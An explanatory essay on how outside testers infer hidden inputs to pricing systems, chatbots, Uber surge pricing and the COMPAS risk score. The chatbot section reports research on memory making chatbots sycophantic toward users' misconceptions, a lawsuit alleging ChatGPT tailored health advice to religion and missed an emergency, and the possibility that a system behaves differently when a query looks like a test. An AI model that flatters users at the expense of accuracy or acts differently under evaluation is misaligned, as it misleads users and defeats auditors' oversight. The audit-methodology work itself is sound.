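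Finding the right number of hidden variables was not enough either. On the same 18 systems, nine models proposed the right number in 69 attempts and succeeded in 8 of those. They succeeded in 11 of the other 93 attempts, a similar rate. Some attempts also succeeded with the wrong mechanism. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed the tests on the two populations with equations that mixed up which population depletes which food store.

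Ji and colleagues made the task easier than a real investigation in one respect. A model could use part of its budget to get the exact value of a hidden variable at one moment. A request for one variable too many returned nothing, which revealed how many there were. An outsider testing a shop's prices can't request the value of a hidden input.

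## What can be learned when one input is hidden but others can be set?

A tester who can't see one input can often still set others. The output is then f(X, U), where f is the system's rule, X is what the tester sets, and U is the hidden input. In the shop with eight prices, suppose the tester can choose whether a customer uses a phone (M) but doesn't know whether the customer has bought there before (R). Then X is M and U is R. To hold distance constant, the tester recruits only people who live near the rival, so every price is either $100 or $108.

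### The average effect of an input

Suppose using a phone adds $8 to the price for a returning customer and nothing for a new one. If each volunteer sends one query, the tester learns what that person pays on a phone or on a computer, but not both. The usual solution is to assign each volunteer a device by coin toss. The toss doesn't depend on whether someone has bought before, so the two groups will contain roughly the same share of returning customers. Other hidden inputs will also be roughly balanced, including ones the tester hasn't thought of. The difference between the groups' average prices is therefore a fair estimate of the phone's average effect on these volunteers.

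Suppose 25% of the volunteers are returning customers. Everyone in the computer group pays $100. The phone group pays an average of

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 108 = $102

so the phone adds $2 on average. If 75% of the volunteers are returning customers, the phone group pays $106 on average and the effect is $6.

Two testers could therefore run flawless experiments on the same shop and report effects of $2 and $6 if one recruited passers-by and the other recruited people on the shop's mailing list. Each figure is the correct average for the people tested, but neither is the shop's rule. The average can also change while the rule stays the same. If the shop's new customers keep coming back, a tester who repeats the experiment a year later might find that the effect has tripled and wrongly conclude that the shop has changed its algorithm.

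The tester can learn more from the individual prices than from the averages. When 25% are returning customers, the phone group pays $102 on average, but three-quarters of the group pay $100 and a quarter pay $108. Since everyone in the computer group pays $100, using a phone must have raised the price by $8 for about a quarter of people. The tester can conclude this without knowing who those people are. This reasoning works only because everyone in the computer group pays the same price.

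### When the effects cancel out

A second shop charges $108 instead of $100 when exactly one of M and R is 1:

| Customer | On a computer | On a phone | Effect of the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $100 | $108 | +$8 |
| Returning | $108 | $100 | −$8 |

Half the customers are returning. The tester tosses coins as before and finds that the average price is $104 in both groups. The phone has no average effect, even though it changes the price for every customer. Looking at individual prices doesn't help this time, because half the people in each group pay $100 and half pay $108. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't help either.

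The tester can still work out how many people the phone *might* affect. Each customer belongs to one of four types: those who pay $108 on both devices, those who pay it on neither, those who pay it only on a phone, and those who pay it only on a computer. Call the shares of the first, third and fourth types s, p and c. The experiment measures two numbers:

- a, the share of the computer group paying $108, which equals s + c
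- b, the share of the phone group paying $108, which equals s + p

The phone affects the people in p and c. Adding the two equations gives

p + c = a + b − 2s

The tester doesn't know s, because nobody used both devices. But s can't be larger than a or b. It also can't be smaller than a + b − 1, since s, p and c together can't exceed 100% of customers, and it can't be negative. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of s into the equation gives

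|a − b| ≤ share affected ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

In the first shop with 25% returning customers, a = 0 and b = 0.25, so both limits are 25% and the answer is exact. In the second shop, a = b = 0.5, so the limits are 0% and 100%, and the tester learns nothing from the experiment about how many people the phone affects.

Statisticians call these Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and they matter in medicine, where a treatment that helps on average may harm some patients. *What's the Harm?* (2022) uses them to bound the share of people a treatment leaves worse off. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the lower bound as max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) and the upper bound as min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the shares of people with a good outcome without and with the treatment. If paying $100 counts as the good outcome, μ₀ and μ₁ are both one half in the second shop. The phone therefore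 raises the price for between none and half of the customers, and lowers it for an equal number.

The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that for every value between them, some possible system has that value and fits the experimental results. A shop that ignored the device and charged $108 to an arbitrary half of its customers would produce the same results as the second shop, even though the device would affect nobody's price.

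A visible characteristic can narrow the range if it is correlated with the hidden input. Suppose half the second shop's customers are over 50, and 90% of these are returning customers, compared with 10% of younger people. Among the over-50s, 90% pay $108 on a computer and 10% pay it on a phone, so using a phone changes the price for at least 80% of them. For younger people the two percentages swap and the minimum is again 80%, so the tester knows that the phone changes the price for at least 80% of all customers. Age is only a proxy for whether someone is a returning customer, but the tester could easily conclude that the shop takes age into account.

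In *The Reach of Treatment Effects*, Li and Zhang (2026) calculate an upper limit on the size of the largest group, defined by visible characteristics, in which a treatment might have had no effect at all. If the limit is small, the treatment affects most kinds of people. They applied the method to data on voter turnout, an HIV trial and writing with AI assistance. It would work in the second shop for a tester who had recorded age. If the tester had recorded nothing related to past purchases, phone and computer users would pay the same mix of prices in every group, and the method could not rule out that using a phone affects nobody's price.

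### Switching the input on the same account

The coin-toss experiment can't determine s because each person uses only one device. In an online shop, a tester can easily fix this by logging in to an account on a computer, noting the price, and then logging in to the same account on a phone. The purchase history is the same both times, so if the price changes, and repeated queries from the same device don't produce similar changes, the switch to the phone caused it.

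In the second shop, changing the phone changes the price by $8 on every account. Testing one account is enough to show that the phone can affect the price. If the price changes on all of 100 randomly chosen accounts, then by the rule of three, the share of unaffected accounts is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Switching devices also sorts the accounts into two groups, because the price goes up on some and down on others. The tester still can't see the hidden input, but the direction of the price change indicates its value for each account. The tester can then ask the account owners about themselves and look for a difference between the groups, which might turn out to be their past purchases.

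The method assumes that the first query doesn't alter the hidden input. Suppose the tester buys something each time. A new customer buying from a computer pays $100, which makes them a returning customer, and then pays $100 when buying from a phone. The tester wrongly concludes that the device makes no difference to this person. Starting with the phone doesn't help, since the customer would then pay $108 twice. A third purchase, on the first device again, would expose the problem because the price there will have changed. Checking the prices without buying anything is simpler.

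Medical researchers often can't switch an input and observe the same patient again, since a patient who has had an operation can't go back to not having had it, so they need the bounds more than someone testing a website does.

### Ashby's two observers

A purchase turns a new customer into a returning one, so the shop's hidden input is a record of the customer's past. Ashby used an imaginary machine to describe how this kind of hidden input looks from outside. The machine has one input and two parts, A and Z. Part A shows a behavior he calls B only when the input is α and Z is in state y. Z is in state y only if the input was μ one step earlier.

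Observer One can see both parts of the system, including Z. She predicts B from the present alone, by checking that the input is α and Z is in state y. Observer Two can't see Z, and finds that α sometimes produces B and sometimes doesn't. When he also looks at earlier inputs, he finds that B appears whenever μ comes just before α. His predictions are now as good as hers, because Z is in state y exactly when the input one step earlier was μ.

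The two observers might then argue about whether the machine has a memory. Two thinks it must, because he needs to know its past to predict what it will do, while One thinks it doesn't, because he can predict that from its present state alone. In Ashby's view, they are talking about different systems, only one of which includes Z, and Two is using memory as a substitute for seeing Z. Whether a machine has a memory therefore depends partly on what the observer can see.

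In Ashby's everyday example, a visitor sees a friend's dog run to a corner and cringe as a car goes past. The behaviour makes no sense until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months earlier. The accident left some trace in the dog that the visitor can't see, so the visitor needs to know the dog's history to explain its behaviour.

A tester can use history to set a hidden input as well as to predict its effects. Someone who opens a new account at the shop knows, without seeing the shop's records, that R = 0 at first and R = 1 after one purchase. They can then try both devices at each value and recover the whole rule for customers near the rival.

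This requires knowing all the relevant history, which is a reason to prefer new accounts to borrowed ones. It also requires the hidden input to depend on what the tester did. For example, a complete record of one person's prompts to a language model is not enough to work out how busy the server was.

### Instacart's price groups

The Instacart tests of September 2025 reversed the coin-toss design, which changes an input and averages over the hidden ones. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners kept the store, items and time the same and let only the shoppers differ, which was a good way to measure how much the hidden inputs mattered. Among items with more than one price, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average.

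The pattern of prices also gave evidence about the hidden input. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. About a quarter of shoppers saw a total of $81.24, nearly a quarter saw $83.82, and 5% saw $86.78. If the system had picked a price separately for each shopper and item, just ten items with two possible prices each would have allowed 1,024 combinations of prices, and very few shoppers would have matched. The matches are strong evidence that the system sorted shoppers into a small number of groups.

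The tests could not establish whether the system chose a shopper's group at random, as Instacart maintained. The investigators checked age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and none of these explained the differences.

That analysis could have missed modest effects, though, because it had 193 usable submissions spread over five tests. The investigators collected shopping history only in the two Target tests, where they recorded only how often people had used Instacart. They also compared average prices, which can hide effects that cancel out, as in the second shop. One shopper whose basket had the lowest total saw the highest prices for peanut butter and baby carrots. A personal characteristic that raised some prices and lowered others might barely change the total.

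The economist Brian Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, lists four reasons why shoppers might see different prices:

- a company varies prices at random to learn how demand responds
- it varies them at random so that competitors can't reliably undercut it
- its prices follow supply and demand over time
- it charges people according to what they are willing to pay

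The third reason is unlikely to explain the results because everyone shopped at the same time. The first two differ only in the company's motive, so prices from a single test could not distinguish them. Albrecht's conclusion that the study found random experiments goes further than the data, since the main evidence for randomness is Instacart's own account.

A stronger test would have combined the coin toss with Ashby's use of history. The investigators could have opened many new accounts, given each a randomly chosen shopping history, and checked whether accounts with different histories ended up in different price groups. If the accounts were split among the groups in the same proportions whatever their history, that would have been good evidence that history didn't matter.

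Another dispute depended on whether the hidden input stays the same over time. Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. Instacart called this "completely wrong", partly because the estimate projected short-term tests over a whole year. The extra cost would add up if a family stayed in an expensive group all year, but it would mostly cancel out if Instacart kept reassigning families at random. The investigators recorded each shopper's prices only once, so their data can't distinguish these cases. Repeating the exercise with the same people every week for a month or two could have done so.

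Instacart has ended its price tests, so nobody can run these follow-up experiments on the original system, but an outsider can check what replaced it. In pricing principles published in 2026, Instacart promises that customers shopping from the same store at the same time will always see the same item prices, and that it will never use personal information to set them. Repeating the September tests would check the first promise, and one confirmed difference would show that Instacart had broken it. It would also largely check the second, because personal data can't be changing a price that is the same for everyone.

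Instacart still offers personalised coupons and discounts, so the final price may depend on personal data even if the listed price does not. A tester should record both prices. In September 2025, every shopper at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some shoppers appeared to get a bigger discount than others.

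A regulator can ask about the hidden inputs directly. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Uber, Walmart and Delta Air Lines, to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each company had 45 days to respond and that the orders were not an accusation of wrongdoing.

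### Hidden inputs in AI chatbots

Someone who types a question into a chatbot sets only part of what the model receives. The operator adds its own instructions, called a *system prompt*, which users normally can't see. Many chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations and add parts of it to new ones. Account settings, such as the subscription plan, a preferred style or connected medical records, can change the answer too. The question is X, and everything else the model receives belongs to U unless the tester can see it.

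A tester can't always reproduce the effect of a system prompt by typing the same words as a user, because the position of the words can also affect the output. In *Position is Power* (2025), researchers gave models information about people's demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All the models showed more bias in their descriptions of people when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models.

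When Wang and colleagues compared chatbots' websites with their APIs, adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API calls barely narrowed the gap in accuracy but explained most of the gap in consistency. For the five models with available prompts, repeated answers through the API matched in correctness 97.2% of the time without the system prompt and 95.4% with it, compared with 94.8% on the websites. One hidden input can therefore account for one difference between two channels but little of another. The public prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might explain more.

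Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested how much memory and settings matter in ordinary use. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts, and sent those prompts to the same models through the API with no user information. When the prompt asked for five companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but only 35% of the answers users received. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

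These differences are large, but memory may not explain all of them, because the websites also added system prompts that the API did not. The researchers got cleaner evidence by simulating users through the API. They added either another person's chat history or a short user profile, then asked 514 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without added information. Both conditions used the same model through the API, so the added text must have caused the drop. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

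Memory can also make a chatbot more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality, and tested three memory systems with five families of models. Memory increased sycophancy in every case. The rate was up to 40% higher than when the researchers left the earlier conversation itself in the prompt. The main cause seems to be that memory systems store short snippets of what the user wrote, which can preserve a mistaken belief but lose the correction that followed.

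The effect isn't universal, however. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally linked memory profiles to more agreement with the user, but not in Llama 4 Scout, and found no increase in GPT 5.1 when it was given information about the user. Memory may not push every chatbot in the same direction, so an average over several chatbots could hide opposite effects.

Many testers deal with memory by turning it off and starting a fresh conversation each time. This sets a hidden input to a known value and makes results easier to reproduce, but the results then apply only to someone with an empty account. Other hidden inputs also remain. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT's website and to the API, with no memory or customisation in either. With GPT-5.3, the website asked the user for more information in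 76% of answers and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% for the website and 77% for the API. The medical content of the answers varied much less, so these differences matter less to someone who only wants to know what advice the model gives.

Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for personal health questions. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. A tester who didn't notice would have treated answers from two products as if they came from one.

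Tests run from an account with no history can miss serious problems. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If so, someone who asked the same questions from a new account might have received good advice every time. Whether a system treats a query as a test can also be a hidden input. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) investigates this possibility for prompts that resemble standard tests of gender bias.

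Testing real users' accounts covers a realistic range of hidden inputs, but the average effect it gives depends on who takes part, as with the $2 and $6 effects in the shop. A tester who suspects a particular input can instead create it through an account's history. To investigate religion, they could open a set of new accounts, mention a religion in an early conversation on a randomly chosen subset, and later ask the same medical question from every account.

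Testers should use several accounts for each version of the conversation, because they know what they typed but not what the memory system stored, and the system might store different things from the same conversation in two accounts. Asking the question on one account with memory on and then off, without saving the first answer, would show whether memory changes the advice for that user.

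## What can be learned when the tester cannot set the inputs?

With many systems, a tester can't choose any of the inputs. A tester can't become an older voter to see which emails a campaign would send, or acquire a criminal record to see how a court's risk score would change. Instead, the tester has to collect records of past cases and look for a rule that explains them. Randomising an input keeps it from being correlated with the hidden inputs. In records of past cases, they may be correlated, so an input can seem to affect the output when the system doesn't use it.

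### How age can seem to affect the price

Suppose a tester gets hold of a list of sales from the shop with eight prices. Every customer on the list lives near the rival and used a phone, so returning customers paid $108 and new ones paid $100. The list gives each customer's age group and price, but not whether they had bought there before. Of the older customers, 60% were returning, compared with 20% of the younger ones. The average prices were therefore

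- older customers: 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 100 = $104.80
- younger customers: 0.2 × 108 + 0.8 × 100 = $101.60

Older customers paid $3.20 more on average, although the shop's rule doesn't use age. Age is a proxy for past purchases, so it helps the tester predict prices slightly better than guessing would. But a customer who gave a younger age on the order form would pay the same price.

Collecting more records doesn't help. With a million sales, split evenly between the age groups, the tester could estimate the gap to within two cents and rule out chance as an explanation, but the estimate would still be $3.20 even though age has no effect.

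The gap would disappear if the tester could see who had bought before, because returning customers of any age pay $108 and new ones pay $100. But a rough measure of the hidden input isn't enough. Suppose the tester asks the customers whether they had bought there before, and one in ten of every kind of customer gets it wrong:

| Customer's answer | Average price, older | Average price, younger |
|---|---|---|
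| Had bought before | $107.45 | $105.54 |
| Had not bought before | $101.14 | $100.22 |

The tester tried to account for past purchases by comparing people who gave the same answer, but the older ones still paid about $1.90 or 90 cents more, depending on the answer. An older customer who claims to be returning is more likely to be right than a younger one, because a larger share of older customers are returning.

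### Campaign emails in 2012

During the 2012 US election, the news organisation ProPublica tried to work out how campaigns decided who received which version of an email. ProPublica could not see the campaigns' databases, so more than 600 readers forwarded it over 30,000 emails and answered questions about themselves. Their answers stood in for whatever the campaigns knew about them.

ProPublica's software, the Message Machine, grouped emails with similar wording as versions of one mailing. It then fitted a decision tree that used a reader's age, sex, income, state and likelihood of voting to predict which version they would get. ProPublica also added a "donation signal" inferred from the emails. If a campaign had usually asked someone for large sums, that person had probably given money before. This was a sensible way to recover a hidden input from earlier outputs, and the donation signal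 was the most common predictor of which version a reader received.

One finding was that Barack Obama's campaign had used age to choose who received an email with the subject line "Good Morning". ProPublica withdrew this finding in a January 2013 correction to *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers*. Amelia Showalter, the campaign's former director of digital analytics, had told the reporters that the email went to random segments of the list, and that fundraising emails were "virtually never targeted based on age".

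This differs from the explanation in the Tow Center report, where Scott Klein, an editor on the project, recalled that the campaign had used donation history. That would make age a proxy, as in the shop. On Showalter's account, no characteristic of the recipients mattered, and the decision tree had found a chance pattern. In both accounts, age was the wrong answer, but the correction is probably the better evidence about that email because it names the email and the campaign official.

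A chance pattern could easily have passed ProPublica's test. ProPublica treated a tree as accurate only if it did well on held-back emails, but the software held back just one email from each version. With two versions, random guessing would get both emails right a quarter of the time. The project had collected more than 2,000 mailings, so even a much stricter test would have let some false patterns through. Holding back more emails would have helped, as would checking whether the same pattern appeared in the campaign's next few mailings.

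Records sometimes contain an accidental experiment. Mel Roseman, a retired teacher in Los Angeles, received two nearly identical emails from the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee within 15 minutes, one asking for $5 and the other for $25. He had donated twice in 2010 and entered his name differently each time, so the committee's software treated him as two people. Both had the same age, income and address, so none of these can explain the different amounts.

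ProPublica concluded that the software expected "Melvin J" to be more generous than "Mel and Gladys Roseman". Another possible explanation is that the committee was testing different amounts at random. Roseman had been getting such pairs of emails since 2010, so a tester could check whether the same name always got the larger request. If it did, the committee was very unlikely to have picked the amount at random for each email, though it could still have randomly assigned each name to a group once and kept it there.

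### Teacher scores and trading plans

Reporters examining New York City's teacher scores had only the outputs. The city's education department used a *value-added model*, which is meant to separate a teacher's contribution to pupils' learning from other influences, such as the pupils' earlier results. A tester can't work out the formula from the scores alone, but can compare the scores with each other. The Tow Center report cites an analysis that found a correlation of only 24% between the same teacher's scores for different pupils or classes.

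Suppose each score is the sum of a part that stays with the teacher and an unrelated part that changes from class to class. The correlation between a teacher's scores for two classes is then the share of the variance that comes from the lasting part, which this figure puts at about a quarter. The other three-quarters might come from chance, from inputs that the reporters couldn't see, or from teachers really doing better with some classes than others. Even the lasting part might reflect the school more than the teacher. The scores are good evidence that the rankings were unreliable, but they don't show why.

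Executives set up stock-trading plans in advance to avoid accusations of insider trading. The Wall Street Journal collected millions of records of trades, but the plans were secret, and almost anything could have triggered a sale.

A tester who searches for the trigger will probably find a variable that fits. Suppose an executive sold shares on ten days, and the tester looks for a variable that rose on the day before every sale. An unrelated variable that rises on half of all days has a 1 in 1,024 chance of rising before all ten sales. But a tester who tries 1,000 such variables has a 62% chance of finding at least one that matches. A match is worth taking seriously only if the variable also predicts later sales.

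The Journal's reporters asked the narrower question of whether any plans seemed to profit from unusually good timing. They used computer simulations to help find plans outside the expected range. This method doesn't require knowing what triggered a sale. However, among many executives, a few will have excellent timing by luck, so an unusual plan is a reason to investigate further, not proof of wrongdoing.

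### Watching Uber from 43 places

Sometimes a tester can set one input and only watch the rest. When Chen and colleagues studied Uber's surge pricing in 2015, they could choose the location for each price request, but not how many drivers were working in Manhattan or how many people wanted a ride. An Uber patent application mentioned both as possible inputs, along with the weather and road traffic.

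The researchers wrote a program that behaved like Uber's passenger app and ran 43 copies of it under separate accounts. Each copy reported a false location and contacted Uber every five seconds. Uber sent back the positions of the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait, and the *surge multiplier*, the number by which it multiplied the normal fare. The team collected two weeks of data in midtown Manhattan and two in downtown San Francisco.

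Each copy showed only eight cars, so copies placed too far apart would miss cars between them, while copies placed too close together would cover only a small area. To measure each copy's range, the researchers "walked" four copies away from the same point until they no longer had any car in common. They chose a radius of 200 metres for Manhattan and 350 metres for San Francisco.

They also checked that they weren't causing the surges they wanted to measure. They put all 43 copies in places where a surge was unlikely, such as a residential neighbourhood at 4 a.m., and the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour.

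From the visible cars, the team estimated supply and demand in each five-minute period:

| Possible input | What the team recorded | What this missed or included by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Number of different cars on the map | Missed some cars, and counted a driver twice if they logged off and on again |
| Demand | Number of cars that disappeared from the map, except near its edge | Missed people who wanted a ride but didn't get one, and included drivers who had stopped work |
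| Waiting time | Uber's own estimate | Possible errors in that estimate |
| Weather and traffic | Nothing | Everything |

A car's disappearance is an indirect sign that someone has hired it. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi app with the same limits as Uber's. They built it from records of every New York taxi ride in 2013, so they could check their results against the real numbers. The method found 97% of the taxis and 95% of the disappearances, which is strong evidence that it would catch most of Uber's cars too. But the simulation doesn't test whether disappearances are a good measure of demand, which is uncertain because cars also disappear when their drivers go home.

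The basic structure of the pricing system was easier to find than the formula. The system updated prices every five minutes. To find the surge areas, the researchers requested prices across each city for eight days and grouped neighbouring locations whose multipliers always matched. This works only where prices surge often enough, because two areas with no surges will always match. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether upper Manhattan was one area or several.

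From April 2015, the multiplier sometimes changed for 20 to 30 seconds and then changed back. With 43 copies running together, the researchers saw that about 90% of these blips affected only one copy at a time, and that the wrong multiplier was always the one from the previous five minutes. They told Uber, whose engineers found a bug that was sending out-of-date prices to random customers. A tester with a single phone might have mistaken the blips for price experiments or personalisation.

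The researchers had less success working out the formula. The multiplier tended to rise as the gap between supply and demand narrowed and as waits got longer, so the researchers inferred that Uber probably used both. But a shortage of free cars also makes people wait longer, so even if the formula used only waiting time, the multiplier would still correlate with the gap between supply and demand.

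They also tried to predict the multiplier five minutes ahead from the current supply gap, wait time and multiplier. Their linear formulas had an R² between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the city and which periods they included. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that Uber used data they couldn't see. That's plausible, given how much demand they couldn't measure, but a linear formula would also predict poorly if surges began only when the number of free cars fell below a cut-off.

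Passengers could still save money without knowing the formula. Around Times Square, someone could have found a lower price 10–20% of the time by ordering a car in a neighbouring surge area and walking there before it arrived. When this worked, it cut the surge multiplier by at least 0.5 more than half the time.

### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a set of scores that the US justice system uses to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. ProPublica published the scores and criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used these records to reconstruct part of the formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

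COMPAS's documentation gives the score for violent reoffending as

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights w₁ to w₅ are secret. The last three inputs are *subscales*, which combine questionnaire answers in undocumented ways. A second score, for reoffending in general, uses criminal involvement and substance abuse instead of violence and noncompliance.

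Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct only some of the answers:

| Subscale | Items available | Score that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |

### Why regression fails with missing items

The obvious method is regression, which finds the weights that best predict the score from the recorded inputs. But the weight on a recorded input will also reflect the effect of any missing input correlated with it.

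Suppose the true formula takes 0.03 off the score for each year of age and adds 0.2 for each point on the vocation and education subscale. Suppose also that people score 0.1 points lower on that subscale, on average, for each year of age. The score of someone a year older will then be lower, on average, by 0.03 because of age itself and by another 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 because of work and education. A regression without the subscale gives age a weight of −0.05, which is two-thirds larger in magnitude than the true weight of −0.03.

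Rudin and colleagues raise this objection to ProPublica's own analysis and to two academic attempts to explain COMPAS. A more flexible model may follow the curve of the scores more closely, but that curve still mixes the effect of age with the effects of all the missing inputs.

### Using the lowest score at each age

In the shop example, the tester can remove the effect of the hidden input, past custom, by comparing the lowest price in each age group, even though past custom is correlated with age. Past custom can only raise the price, so the customers who paid least in each group are those for whom it added nothing. Older phone users near the rival paid $3.20 more on average, but the lowest price in both age groups was $100. If the shop did add $3 for older customers, their lowest price would be $103.

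Rudin and colleagues applied the same idea to COMPAS. Apart from the two age terms, everything in the formula should raise the score or leave it unchanged. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone who has zero on every subscale and was first arrested at their current age. They plotted against age the *raw scores*, which COMPAS later converts to a 1-to-10 scale, and traced the lower edge of the points.

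If the published formula were right, the edge would be a straight line. It curved instead. The researchers approximated it with several straight pieces, using 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent one:

| Score | Approximate age range | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
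| Violent | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent | Over 48 | −0.026 |

The violent score falls by about 0.6 between the ages of 18 and 21, and by less than half as much between 50 and 60.

The lower edge can't separate the two age terms in the formula, because everyone on it should have the same age now as at their first arrest. The slopes may therefore combine the two effects. This doesn't weaken the main finding, because two straight lines can't add up to a curve.

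### What the method assumes

The method replaces an assumption that the missing inputs are unrelated to age with four different ones.

**At most ages, the records include someone with the lowest possible value of everything else.** If all the older customers on the shop's list had been returning customers, their lowest price would have been $108, and the tester would have concluded that age added $8. The researchers could check this assumption fully for criminal involvement, partly for violence and noncompliance, and not at all for the other two subscales. They argue that the lowest-risk answers are common enough because the questions ask about things like whether the person has a job.

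This seems least secure for the youngest defendants. Many 18-year-olds have no steady job or haven't finished school. If nearly all of them score above zero on vocation and education, the lower edge will be too high at 18 and fall too steeply just afterwards, where the reported slope is steepest. The curve at later ages is harder to explain this way.

**The terms are added together.** This rules out interactions, such as a formula that gives past arrests more weight for young people. With such an interaction, the lower edge would still describe people with no criminal history, but subtracting it from other people's scores would not remove the whole effect of age.

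**Only the two age terms can lower the score.** Suppose a good work record also took points off. If people of every age could earn the same deduction, the whole edge would shift down but keep its shape. If only people over 30 could earn it, the edge would bend for a reason other than the age term.

The lowest score at each age goes to someone who was first arrested at that age and scores zero on every subscale. Otherwise, some people with a criminal history would score lower than people of the same age without one, which would be an odd design for a risk score.

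A single mistake, such as a wrong date of birth, can also create a false minimum. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people for each score, whose points lay clearly below the rest. The method suits COMPAS because a computer calculates the score with no random element. In a shop that gave occasional random discounts, the lowest price would reflect the biggest discount anyone had received.

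### What was left after removing age

The researchers subtracted the estimated age term from everyone's score and tried to explain the remainder. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. They offered several possible reasons, including that their data had errors, that they and the county counted past crimes differently, and that the score depended heavily on questionnaire items they didn't have.

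They then looked at race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* had reported in 2016 that black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher violent-risk score, after controlling for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. But its regression used three broad age groups, and race and age were correlated in the data.

For example, an age group might cover everyone from 18 to 24, with the black defendants in it averaging 19 and the white defendants 21. At 0.205 per year, the age difference alone would make the black defendants' average score about 0.4 higher than the white defendants'. In a regression that treats everyone in the group as the same age, that gap could appear as an effect of race.

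Rudin and colleagues found that adding race to their models hardly improved the predictions. For the general score, it reduced a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that, once age and criminal history are accounted for, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

The gap between groups could be larger than that error suggests. If two equally large groups differed by 0.22 points on average, leaving group membership out of a model would raise its error by about this much. For someone in their twenties, an age difference of about four years has the same effect as 0.22 points. The result is consistent with weak or no dependence on race, but it isn't evidence that any gap is too small to matter.

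A score shown not to use race could still be higher for black defendants for other reasons. *Risk/Needs Assessments*, by equivant, states that race is not part of any calculation of a risk score. That could be true even if a question about how hard it is to find a well-paid job acts as a proxy for race. Rudin and colleagues suspected that the subscales for work and substance abuse, the two for which they had no data, were both highly correlated with race.

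### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe published a reply in the same journal. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote parts of it and respond in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the researchers had mistaken an informal description in a practitioners' guide for a complete technical one, and that "discussions of appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that COMPAS may transform age before using it, which would produce a curve. This reading is reasonable, but the passage they quote doesn't explicitly list age among the transformed variables.

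The reply also identified a weakness in one of the checks. Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without age to show that no effect of age remained after the subtraction. But both versions included age at first arrest, from which a flexible model might partly infer a person's age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The objection weakens their claim to have removed the whole effect of age, but it doesn't affect the curve itself, which they had found without those models.

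The two sides also disagreed about how many inputs COMPAS uses. The researchers had described it as using up to 137 variables, the number on the questionnaire. After Northpointe objected, they agreed that the violent score depends on at most 26 of them, the total for its three subscales. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had said that the COMPAS risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items assess defendants' needs.

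Much of this disagreement may be about what counts as an input. The published formula for the violent score has five terms, but changing one of the questionnaire answers used to compute a subscale could still change the score. The individual answers therefore meet the definition of a relevant input.

In the most useful part of their reply, Jackson and Mendoza stated that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared in the plot of the general score against criminal involvement. They now thought that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. An input that the tester measures wrongly can look like one that hardly matters, and in this case the researchers learned of the mistake from the operator.

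### Scores that look too low

A tester who doesn't know the formula can still look for inconsistent scores. In 2024, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues applied a formal notion of consistency to COMPAS's risk scores and supervision recommendations. A tester could run a simple version of such a test by looking for pairs of people in which one has at least as much risk on every recorded factor but gets a lower score.

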